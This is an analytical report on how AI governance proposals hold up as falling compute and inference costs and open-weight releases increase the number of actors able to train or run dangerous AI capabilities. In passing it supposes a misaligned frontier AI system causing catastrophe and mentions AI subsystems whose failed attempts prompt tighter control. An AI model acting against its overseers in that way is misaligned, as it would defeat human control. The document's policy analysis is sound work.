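# How AI governance proposals hold up as the number of capable actors grows

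## Who counts as a capable actor, and why their number matters

AI governance covers the laws, treaties and company rules that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns a few dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Any proposal for controlling these capabilities rests on an assumption about how many parties need controlling. A treaty among three governments, a licence for ten companies and a speed limit for thirty million drivers are different kinds of law, and what works for the companies may be useless for the drivers. The number of capable actors is also growing, because the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance keeps falling.

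A capable actor is a person, firm or state that can train or run an AI system with a specified capability. The number of capable actors depends on which capability is specified. Vast numbers of people can produce a fluent essay with AI, but very few organisations can train a frontier system, meaning one of the most capable in existence at a given time. To compare different years, it helps to track the cost of a fixed capability, which is a set level of performance such as writing working software exploits unaided.

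Actors that can train a model need to be counted separately from those that can run one. Training a model means using enormous quantities of data to adjust its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that turn an input into an output. The effort is usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) required. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's digest of an international expert review.

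Running a finished model is a much smaller undertaking than training one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes several ways an actor who could never train a model may still get to use one. The developer may sell access through an online service, and can then refuse requests or close accounts. The developer may instead publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify, and that nobody can recall. Someone may also steal the weights. A customer of an online service is therefore a capable actor only as long as the provider allows, whereas someone with a copy of the weights remains one permanently.

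The number of actors who can run a model also tends to grow faster than the number who can train one. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) explain why in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. The cost of running a model depends mainly on its size, and under the standard training recipe, the compute needed to train a model rises with the square of its size. If running and training costs both fall tenfold, a user on the same budget can run a model ten times larger, which took a hundred times as much compute to train, while a developer on the same budget gets only ten times as much training compute.

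### Five regimes

The proposals mainly use five kinds of rule. Licensing requires an actor to get official permission before training, releasing or running a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, and it can be absolute (a fixed number) or relative (tied to the largest training run). Under inspection, a regulator or treaty body checks whether chips, sites and training runs comply with the rules. Structured access lets people use a model through a service the developer controls, without receiving the weights. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, and it deters people to the extent that they expect to have to pay.

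Licences, thresholds and inspection mostly affect those who train models, while structured access mostly affects those who run them. Another approach is adaptation, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. An example is teaching office staff to recognise fraudulent emails. A credible threat of punishment also counts as adaptation under this definition, so liability belongs both with adaptation and with the measures aimed at those who train or run models.

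### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues built a simple model of who gets a capability and when. Two conversions link money to performance. Hardware price performance, f_h, turns dollars into a budget of operations, and algorithmic efficiency, f_a, turns that budget into performance:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Chips get cheaper and algorithms improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is the fall in the investment needed to reach a given level of performance. For example, an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same investment produces a more capable model.

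Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* describes three developers with constant budgets: a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual. At first, none of them can reach the performance required for a dangerous capability, X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it first, then the company, and eventually the individual. But the large investor also keeps advancing, and by the time the company has X, the investor has Y, which is more dangerous still. A government then faces a growing number of actors with X and a small group with Y, and a rule designed for the small group may do nothing about the others.

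The model assumes that budgets stay constant, that every developer benefits equally from efficiency gains, and that each can use only AI models it has trained. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge all three simplifications. In fact, the leading developers' budgets have grown much faster than others', which widens their lead. Whenever a developer publishes a model's weights, the number of capable actors jumps at once instead of rising gradually.

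Equal sharing is the most doubtful of the three. An earlier estimate had credited better algorithms with a 22,000-fold saving in compute from 2012 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without important innovations from that period. Their experiments and a survey of other work could account for less than a 100-fold saving at small scale. Most of the remainder came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, mainly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this bias toward large-scale training as established. If it is right, the number of small trainers grows more slowly than the simple model suggests, though the number of actors who can run a published model is unaffected.

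Whether developers with small budgets ever catch up with the biggest spenders depends on how performance is measured. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the measure has an upper bound, as a test score does, a developer on a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose spending grows exponentially. If the measure has no upper bound, like the length of the tasks a system can complete, the gap can last forever. Many dangerous capabilities resemble the bounded case. For example, an attacker whose model reliably reproduces a software flaw already has what the attack requires, so a better model adds little. Other quantities, such as the number of targets under attack or the speed of adjustment to an active defender, may have no upper bound. The theorem still holds when algorithmic progress is uneven, provided that small developers' efficiency keeps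 improving at some rate, but catching up must then take longer.

### Tens, thousands and millions

The price of a project gives only a rough estimate of how many actors could carry it out. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), which is about engineered plagues, illustrates how the number grows as the price falls. About two dozen people and families could have paid for a $50 billion project, 228 for a $10 billion one and 2,755 for a $1 billion one. A fiftyfold fall in price therefore multiplies the possible buyers by more than a hundred, not counting firms, universities and states. These figures overstate how many would succeed, since a large training run also requires scarce engineers.

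For judging most rules, it is precise enough to know whether capable actors number in the tens, thousands or millions. Tens of organisations train large models from scratch. Bernardi and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The number rises to thousands when a mid-sized company or a university laboratory can afford to train a capability, and to millions when the capability runs on equipment people already own. Chess has reached the millions. Beating the world champion once took a famous machine, but Fogelson and colleagues point out that any budget smartphone can now do it. The count can also differ for a single AI capability, with tens of actors able to train it and millions able to run it.

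The bands matter because small risks add up. Suppose that each of N actors has the same probability p of causing a disaster in some period, and that what one does has no bearing on the others. All of them avoid disaster with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)^N

and the expected number of disasters is N × p. With p at 1 in 10,000, the results are these:

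| Actors (N) | Chance of at least one disaster | Expected disasters | p that would hold the chance at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3% | 0.003 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 39% | 0.5 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 1,000,000 | practically certain | 100 | 1 in 330 million |

The probability reaches 50% at about 6,900 actors. To keep the total risk from a million actors as low as the risk from thirty, a government would have to make each actor about 33,000 times less dangerous.

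Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation would last. If E entities can each end civilisation and each does so with probability P in a year, the median time until one does is about 0.7/(E × P) years. Sotos counted almost 180,000 scientists with five or more papers on genetic techniques over eight years, as a rough upper limit on the number of people with the relevant skill. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* gives a median of 3.8 years for a population of that size if each person has a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation. For 2,755 entities, the median is 251 years. Nobody has measured P for these technologies or for any AI capability, so the calculations show how risk scales with the number of actors but not how high the risk is.

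### What the formula leaves out

Real actors differ in how dangerous they are. For a given average p, the chance of at least one disaster is higher when some actors are far more dangerous than others. In the limiting case that Sotos describes, one person acquires the technology in order to use it, and everyone else's restraint becomes irrelevant. A rule that lowers the average p by making careful firms more careful may then achieve very little.

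Actors are also not independent. If thousands of firms run copies of one open-weight model with the same hidden flaw, their failures tend to happen together, so the chance of at least one disaster is lower than the formula gives, but the damage when one occurs is greater. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), on AI systems that improve AI systems, considers an extreme case in which a second developer who starts the process adds no risk beyond that created by the first. People make a similar argument for going ahead when they say that a rival will take the risk anyway. Rivalry can also raise p. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how competitors who fear defeat accept dangers they would otherwise refuse, in which case each new rival makes the existing ones more reckless.

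People also learn from near misses. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls the formula naive for a company running many AI subsystems, because staff who notice one failed attempt will tighten control before the next. A whole society can do the same, but only if the early attempts fail and are noticed. Defences can lower the other term, E. Sotos counts an entity toward E only if it can both obtain the weapon and deliver it, so a good enough defence lowers E even if it doesn't stop anyone from obtaining the weapon. Extra actors may also help, a possibility the formula leaves out. Fogelson and colleagues contrast the pessimistic view it expresses, that one misaligned frontier system (one whose aims depart from what people want) is enough for catastrophe, with the view that defence accumulates across many well-behaved systems.

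Adding capable actors can raise the risk of harm even when they all mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse a group of such agents, any one of whom can act for all, for instance by publishing a hazardous discovery. Each agent estimates, with some random error, whether the step would do good, so the most optimistic agent determines whether it is taken. Suppose the step is actually harmful, by one standard deviation of those errors. A lone agent wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about half, and with twenty it is 97%.

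Their remedy is for agents to hold back more as the number of others who could act rises, or to defer to a vote, which is difficult when the agents cannot identify one another. They concede that history gives this remedy uncertain support, since mavericks and whistleblowers have often been right, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* develops that point. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that the curse is not inherent in collective action, because agents who know they are fallible can correct for it. That objection is fair when the actors are a handful of careful laboratories, but it offers little reassurance when they are a million strangers.

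### How regimes break, and what a small number costs

A regime can fail as the number of capable actors grows. The regulator may have too many cases, because an office that examines thirty developers in depth each year cannot do the same for 5,000. Dangerous actors may also fall outside the rules, either because their training runs are below a threshold or because they work in a permissive country. Bernardi and colleagues argue that rules tied to an absolute level of capability would come to cover ever smaller developers and perhaps, one day, private citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. They note that rules tied to relative performance stay manageable, but leave everyone below the cutoff to other measures.

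One provider who does not comply may also undo the benefit of the others' compliance, for example by publishing model weights without safeguards. If each provider independently has a 99% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is about 74% with thirty providers and about 5% with three hundred. Finally, offenders may be impossible to find or unable to pay for the harm they cause. Lawyers call those who cannot pay judgment-proof, and the prospect of a lawsuit only partly deters them.

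These failures, and the ease of bargaining in a small group, support the case for non-proliferation, the policy of keeping capable actors few. Pilz and colleagues note that a joint pause in development probably works only while few actors have the capability in question. But non-proliferation also concentrates power. Fogelson and colleagues write that firms or states with exclusive capabilities could dictate terms of use, restrict applications that are harmful or merely disadvantageous to themselves, and keep the profits. Bernardi and colleagues add that open release spreads decision-making power and lets outsiders scrutinise models. They also note that blocking access to virology knowledge to stop terrorists may hinder students and scientists trying to fight disease.

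Risk can also be high when N is small. Sotos estimates that about two people can end civilisation with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia, and few people would call that arrangement safe. If abuse of power counts as a disaster, p could be far higher for each of thirty dominant actors than for each of a million ordinary users.

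## How falling costs add capable actors

The cost of a given capability limits how many actors can have it, and that cost has been falling several-fold a year. The cost of training a model determines how many actors could build the capability themselves. The cost of running a model matters to a much larger group. For that group, one developer's decision to publish a model can matter more than years of falling costs.

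### The price of training

Training gets cheaper as hardware delivers more computing per dollar and as better algorithms and data reduce the computing needed. The two gains multiply, so if a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing as it did a year ago and training needs a third as many operations, the cost falls by a factor of 1.4 × 3, or 4.2.

Cheaper hardware accounts for the smaller share of the fall in AI costs. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that the price of AI performance falls 13-fold a year and describes this as six times faster than the fall in the price of computing. If the comparison is between exponential rates, which is the natural reading, computing gets cheaper by about 1.5-fold a year. Cheaper computing alone would then take about 27 years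 to reduce the cost of a $100 million training run to $1,000.

Estimates of the saving from algorithms and data vary far more. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3- to 60-fold for the yearly fall in training compute needed to reach a given capability level. The low figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works.

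The MIRI analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. For each of several scores on a combined index of benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), MIRI identified every model that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model had needed. A line through those models gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score. The average fall, weighted toward scores with better data, is about 60-fold a year, and the median is 16-fold. MIRI forecasts a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

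This measures catch-up, meaning how quickly it gets cheaper to match what another developer has already done. Catch-up includes help from the earlier model, such as using its outputs as training data. It can be much faster than progress at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to copy. Catch-up is the right measure for counting capable actors because almost everyone who acquires a dangerous capability will do so after another developer has.

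In some well-known cases, developers have caught up quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close within months to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1. A small academic team also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months of its release.

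In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho surveys estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. He finds that many of the trend lines rest on a handful of models, which is too few to give a reliable rate. At one score, the MIRI method gives a 30,000-fold fall per year. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, matched its performance and used about a fifth of the compute. If that monthly rate held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or roughly 240 million. A more likely explanation for the gap is that xAI trained Grok 4 inefficiently.

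Other researchers fit an equation relating compute, capability and release date across many models. Their central estimates mostly lie between 3-fold and 20-fold a year, with wide margins. Ho, who produced some of these estimates, concedes that one of the papers assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, and that dropping this false assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine. Public data on the compute used in later stages of training is also scarce. Ho's best guess is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says the numbers might change from one day to the next.

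Experiments give lower estimates. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds algorithmic progress of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size fixed. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, described in the previous section, imply about 2.2-fold a year for training runs of 10^23 operations. The gain can depend strongly on scale. In the same experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as compute-efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the figure for 10^23 is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

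Similar numbers can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three estimates: an Epoch AI finding that the compute required for training halves every eight months (about 2.8-fold a year), a guess of 4-fold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of 3-fold by Gundlach and colleagues. The last is about the cost of running models, so its similarity to the other two doesn't confirm them.

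Much of the dispute is over which advances small trainers can take from others. Ho suspects that most of the measured progress comes from better data, including text that stronger models generate, and that much of the rest comes from a few innovations that help mainly in large training runs. Small trainers can use the data but gain little from those innovations. A rate of progress near 10-fold a year is therefore plausible for them while they have stronger models to copy, and closer to 3-fold if they don't.

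### From $100 million to $1,000

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability costs $100 million today. To come within reach of an individual with $1,000, the price has to fall by a factor of 100,000. If it falls by a factor g each year, the wait in years is

t = log(100,000) / log(g)

If algorithms give a 3-fold saving each year and hardware gives a 1.37-fold gain, slightly less than the rate above, then g is 4.1 and the wait is about eight years. The wait is five years if g is 10, and under three if g is 60. With Gundlach's 1.6-fold saving from algorithms instead, g is 2.2 and the wait is almost fifteen years.

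These figures are based on the total cost falling 10-fold or 60-fold. If those factors cover only the reduction in operations, and better hardware cuts the cost a further 1.37-fold, the waits shorten to about 4.4 and 2.6 years.

The date depends on the logarithm of the rate, so even large differences between fast rates change it little. Moving from 10-fold to 60-fold brings it forward by only about two years, while at the slow end, going from 4.1-fold to 2.2-fold delays it by more than six. A government that wants to know how long it has would therefore learn more from ruling out the slow estimates than from settling whether the fast ones are right.

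The calculation assumes that the price falls at a steady rate until it has dropped by a factor of 100,000. The measured trends cover much smaller drops, and nobody knows whether a $1,000 training run could ever produce every capability that now costs $100 million.

### From price to a number of actors

Converting a price into a count of capable actors takes an assumption about how many have, and would spend, each sum. A common choice for wealth and company size is a power law. Let N(c) be the number of actors able and willing to spend c dollars on the project, and suppose that thirty of them would spend $100 million:

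N(c) = 30 × ($100 million / c)^α

Thirty is an illustrative starting point, consistent with the tens of organisations that train large models today. The exponent α describes how fast the number of buyers grows as the price falls. A tenfold price cut brings about three times as many buyers if α is 0.5, ten times as many if α is 1, and about twenty-five times as many if α is 1.4.

The counts of large private fortunes in the previous section give a rough estimate of α. When the cost falls from $10 billion to $1 billion, the number of people and families who could pay it rises about twelvefold, which puts α near 1.1. For a fall from $50 billion to $10 billion, α is about 1.4. But most rich people don't want to train an AI model, and interest may grow more slowly than the ability to pay, so the table also includes a column for the low value.

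| Price of training | Actors if α = 0.5 | Actors if α = 1 | Actors if α = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| $10 million | 95 | 300 | 750 |
| $1 million | 300 | 3,000 | 19,000 |
| $100,000 | 950 | 30,000 | 480,000 |
| $10,000 | 3,000 | 300,000 | 12 million |
| $1,000 | 9,500 | 3 million | 300 million |

Even at the same price of $1,000, estimates of the number of capable actors range from under ten thousand to 300 million, roughly the population of the United States.

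The count grows each year by a factor of g^α, so the exponent and the rate of price decline matter jointly. Here is how long the number of trainers would take to go from thirty to one million:

| Yearly fall in price | Years if α = 0.5 | Years if α = 1 | Years if α = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1-fold | 14.8 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| 10-fold | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 60-fold | 5.1 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

Researchers have studied the rate of price decline extensively, but α for AI training is a guess. A forecast that millions of people will be able to train some capability by a given year depends on both.

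The formula also leaves out costs that don't fall with the price of computing. If the project needs $1 million of skilled engineers' time however cheap chips become, the total can never drop below $1 million, and with α at 1 the count stops rising at 3,000. Published code and AI systems that do engineering work would lower that minimum, and the count would rise again. The table also counts everyone who could train the model, most of whom would never misuse it.

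### The price of running a model

Researchers have more data on the cost of running models, because providers publish their prices. In an early series, Epoch AI followed leading models on six benchmarks over three years and tracked the cheapest way to match various milestones. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024, Phi 4 scored 53% on the same questions for $0.12 per million tokens. The fitted trend showed the price of matching GPT-4's score on those questions falling 40-fold each year. Across all the milestones, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and the fastest declines were the most recent, so they may not last.

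Price per token can mislead because models differ in how many tokens they use. The problem has grown with reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the lowest available token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on tests of science, mathematics and software repair. They estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and performance.

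Prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year, well below most of Epoch AI's earlier figures. For software repair, the estimate rests on only 21 data points. To find out how much of the decline came from better algorithms, the researchers repeated the analysis with open-weight models. Anyone can host and sell these models, so competition keeps their price close to the cost of the hardware. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, the researchers were left with a decline of about 3-fold a year.

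Roodman and Bye reported the most recent estimate in September 2026. They found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell 13-fold a year across five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on the science test GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year for game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), measures the decline from 2023, and coarser evidence suggests that costs had been falling at a similar pace since late 2021.

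Prices fall faster than average when a level of performance is new, which matters for new dangerous capabilities. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach that level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors arrive. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern on the science test, where prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. A regulator who plans around the average will underestimate how quickly a new capability gets cheaper in its first year.

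Estimates of how fast costs are falling also depend on how the trend is fitted. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks* applies three standard line-fitting methods to the same data on the cost of reaching given scores on a programming benchmark. Depending on the method, the cost halves every 2.4, 1.4 or 1.0 months, so the estimated fall over a year ranges from about 30-fold to about 3,000-fold.

The figures that give the most reason for scepticism about falling costs come from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which uses 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models to build a price index of the kind statistical agencies use. Quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year over 2025 and 2026, or roughly half each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

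Much of the gap between a 2-fold and a 13-fold fall comes from the choice of models. Zhu's index covers the whole market, including poor-value models, while Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest way to reach a score. Gundlach and colleagues also found that declines were slower by almost a factor of two when they included every model. An actor who wants a dangerous capability needs only one cheap model that works, so the cheapest option better indicates how many actors can afford it. A fall of around 10-fold a year is a reasonable central estimate for the cost of reaching a fixed score, though it may be too high for long tasks that take many attempts.

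Running a model costs a fraction of a cent per question, so price hardly restricts who can run one at all. Access depends on whether the developer allows it.

### What one open release does

While a model stays closed, the number of actors who can run it without asking anyone may be one, or a few tens if several developers have built something equivalent. Once a developer publishes the weights, this number no longer depends on the cost of training, because nobody has to repeat a $100 million training run to use the result. In the table of training prices above, the count took years to move from the top row to the bottom. After a release, the same change can happen in a day among people with suitable hardware.

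Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the graphics processors that do most AI computing), yet a cluster of only a few can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and must be held in fast memory while the model runs. A consumer graphics card with 32 gigabytes holds about a thirtieth of that, while eight data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes each would be just enough. Such a machine costs far more than most households can afford, but a great many companies, universities and criminal groups could buy one, and others can rent one by the hour. The largest open models therefore add thousands of capable actors or more on the day of release, but not everyone with a computer.

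Smaller models reach many more people than large ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. This holds on several measures, including tests of science and general knowledge and a ranking based on users' preferences. So a capability can spread from a few companies to the owners of expensive servers when somebody publishes a large model, and then to the owners of gaming computers when a small model catches up.

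Epoch AI adds that models which run on personal computers are accessible to billions of people. This overstates the immediate effect, since many personal computers lack a powerful graphics card. But millions of people own such cards, which is enough to put a capability in the highest of the three bands. General tests may also be a poor guide to particular dangers, and a later section covers open models' lag in hacking ability.

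It is hard to forecast from cost data how many actors can run a model, because the number also depends on whether companies release their models, and they change their minds about that. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open models. By early 2026, according to Epoch AI, the company was reportedly preparing to keep its next generation closed, at least at first. Baidu moved in the opposite direction and published the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's success as a reason. A dozen firms, each deciding for its own commercial reasons, can therefore determine whether tens or millions of people can run a given capability.

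### What slows the spread

Frontier capabilities keep getting more expensive to reach. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include research and serving customers as well as training, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of training a new capability.

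The more a capability costs at first, the longer it takes to become cheap. If each year's new capabilities cost h times as much to reach as the previous year's, and prices fall g-fold a year, the wait grows by log(h)/log(g) years each year. With h at 4, the wait grows by 0.6 years if prices fall 10-fold a year, and by almost a full year if they fall only 4.1-fold. In the slower case, a capability that first appears next year would reach $1,000 about two years later than one that appears today. If prices fall slowly, rising costs at the frontier therefore keep the number of trainers considerably lower.

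Using the best models is also getting more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and spend longer reasoning. On the science test, about half of the progress over time came with higher spending on running the model. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of o3 on a set of abstract puzzles. An attacker who needed a hundred attempts at that price would have to spend $300,000, even with unrestricted access to the model.

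A developer can spread the cost of training over every later use but must pay to run the model each time, so heavy computation at the time of use is an obstacle for small actors. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that this obstacle probably won't last, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls so quickly. If that cost falls 10-fold a year, the $300,000 attack would cost $3,000 after two years. The obstacle therefore delays the growth in capable actors more than it limits it, though it will still restrict how many targets a poor attacker can pursue at once.

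Small developers' dependence on stronger models is a more serious limit. Training on another model's outputs, often loosely called distillation, is one of the main ways they catch up. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the original. For today's models and a broad range of abilities, Epoch AI estimates, on weak evidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold, which it considers too little to close a tenfold gap. Gaps of that size are common. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

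Distillation does not require much copied text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from conversations with Anthropic's Claude. But the method works only if small trainers can access the stronger model. A leading developer could keep its best models to itself or offer them only to selected customers, which would leave small trainers to do much more of the work themselves. They already have to do some of it, because a model appears to need its own large-scale trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task.

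Distillation also works less well as the copy gets smaller, which matters for anything meant to run on a home computer. DeepSeek trained a family of smaller models on R1's outputs, and the results, which Epoch AI collects, depend heavily on the test:

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion copy | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
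| 7-billion copy | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| 1.5-billion copy | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Active parameters are those the model uses for each token. On MATH, a set of school competition problems, the smallest copy keeps 86% of the original's score. On AIME, a harder competition, it keeps 36%. On GPQA, where guessing among four options would earn 25%, it loses most of the original's advantage over chance. Judging by MATH alone would therefore overstate how much of the original's capability now fits on a phone.

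The falling-cost data may contain the same distortion. Developers can tune a small model for well-known tests, and test questions can leak into training data. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, often do worse than its larger models on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Zhu tested how much leaked questions could matter by removing the benchmarks with signs of contamination. The ranking of models barely changed, but the yearly price trend moved by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the original estimate. A benchmark can therefore rank models well and still mismeasure how fast a capability is getting cheaper.

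Small models' uneven performance is less reassuring when one narrow skill is enough to cause harm. Epoch AI notes that distillation can save far more compute for a specific capability than for broad ability. An attacker who wants a model that finds flaws in one kind of software doesn't need it to perform well in history or chemistry, and may be able to train or run it well before a small model can match frontier models overall.

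## Licensing and compute thresholds for the largest developers

The number of actors who can train a frontier model has stayed small because each generation of models costs more than the last. Licensing proposals take advantage of this by having governments regulate the few developers with the largest training runs before cheaper versions of their models exist. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) sets out the standard proposal, which includes official safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and a regulator able to enforce the standards, possibly by licensing frontier models.

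### Why regulators start with the largest training runs

A licensing scheme needs a rule for who has to apply. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that training compute is the best available basis for that rule. Models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors, and fewer errors tend to go with greater capability. A new dangerous ability will therefore probably appear first in one of the largest training runs. Compute is also roughly proportional to cost, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

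The other main advantage is that a developer can estimate training compute before the run begins, whereas a regulator can't test a model's capabilities until the model exists. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at full speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A run of 10^25 operations would therefore occupy 10,000 such chips for a little over five weeks, and longer in practice, since chips rarely reach full speed. A cloud company that supplies the chips can check the total without learning how the model works. A developer can stay below the threshold by using less compute, but will usually end up with a weaker model.

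Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to serve as an initial filter that picks out models that deserve a closer look. A developer that crossed the threshold would have to notify the government, evaluate the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards the developer needs. They also allow precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, as long as the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

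Their recommendation that regulators count only pre-training compute is now outdated. They made it because later stages usually added about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. The EU's AI Act instead counts all the compute used to improve a model before its release. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the later stages have become increasingly important and expensive since late 2024. A rule that ignored them would now miss a growing share of the effort that goes into a model.

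### How many models cross the line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will cross various thresholds by 2028. Kumar and Manning fit their model to 296 entries from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. A model counts as notable if it is highly cited, expensive, widely used, record-setting or historically important.

Kumar and Manning first project the total computing devoted to AI. They average two estimates of its annual growth, 3.4-fold from an earlier forecast and 6.3-fold from historical data, and give the first three times the weight of the second, which yields about 4.1-fold. They assume that 40% of this computing goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past. In 2023,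 for example, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. Finally, they assume that the largest run uses between 5% and 50% of a year's training compute, draw models at random until the compute runs out, and repeat the simulation 1,000 times.

The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three rows count all models released up to the end of the year, and the last row counts only that year's new models.

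| Training compute | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

An absolute training-compute threshold covers more new models each year. At 10^25 FLOP, the median forecast is 22 new models in 2025 and 48 in 2028. A threshold set relative to the largest training run to date covers about 15 a year over the same period.

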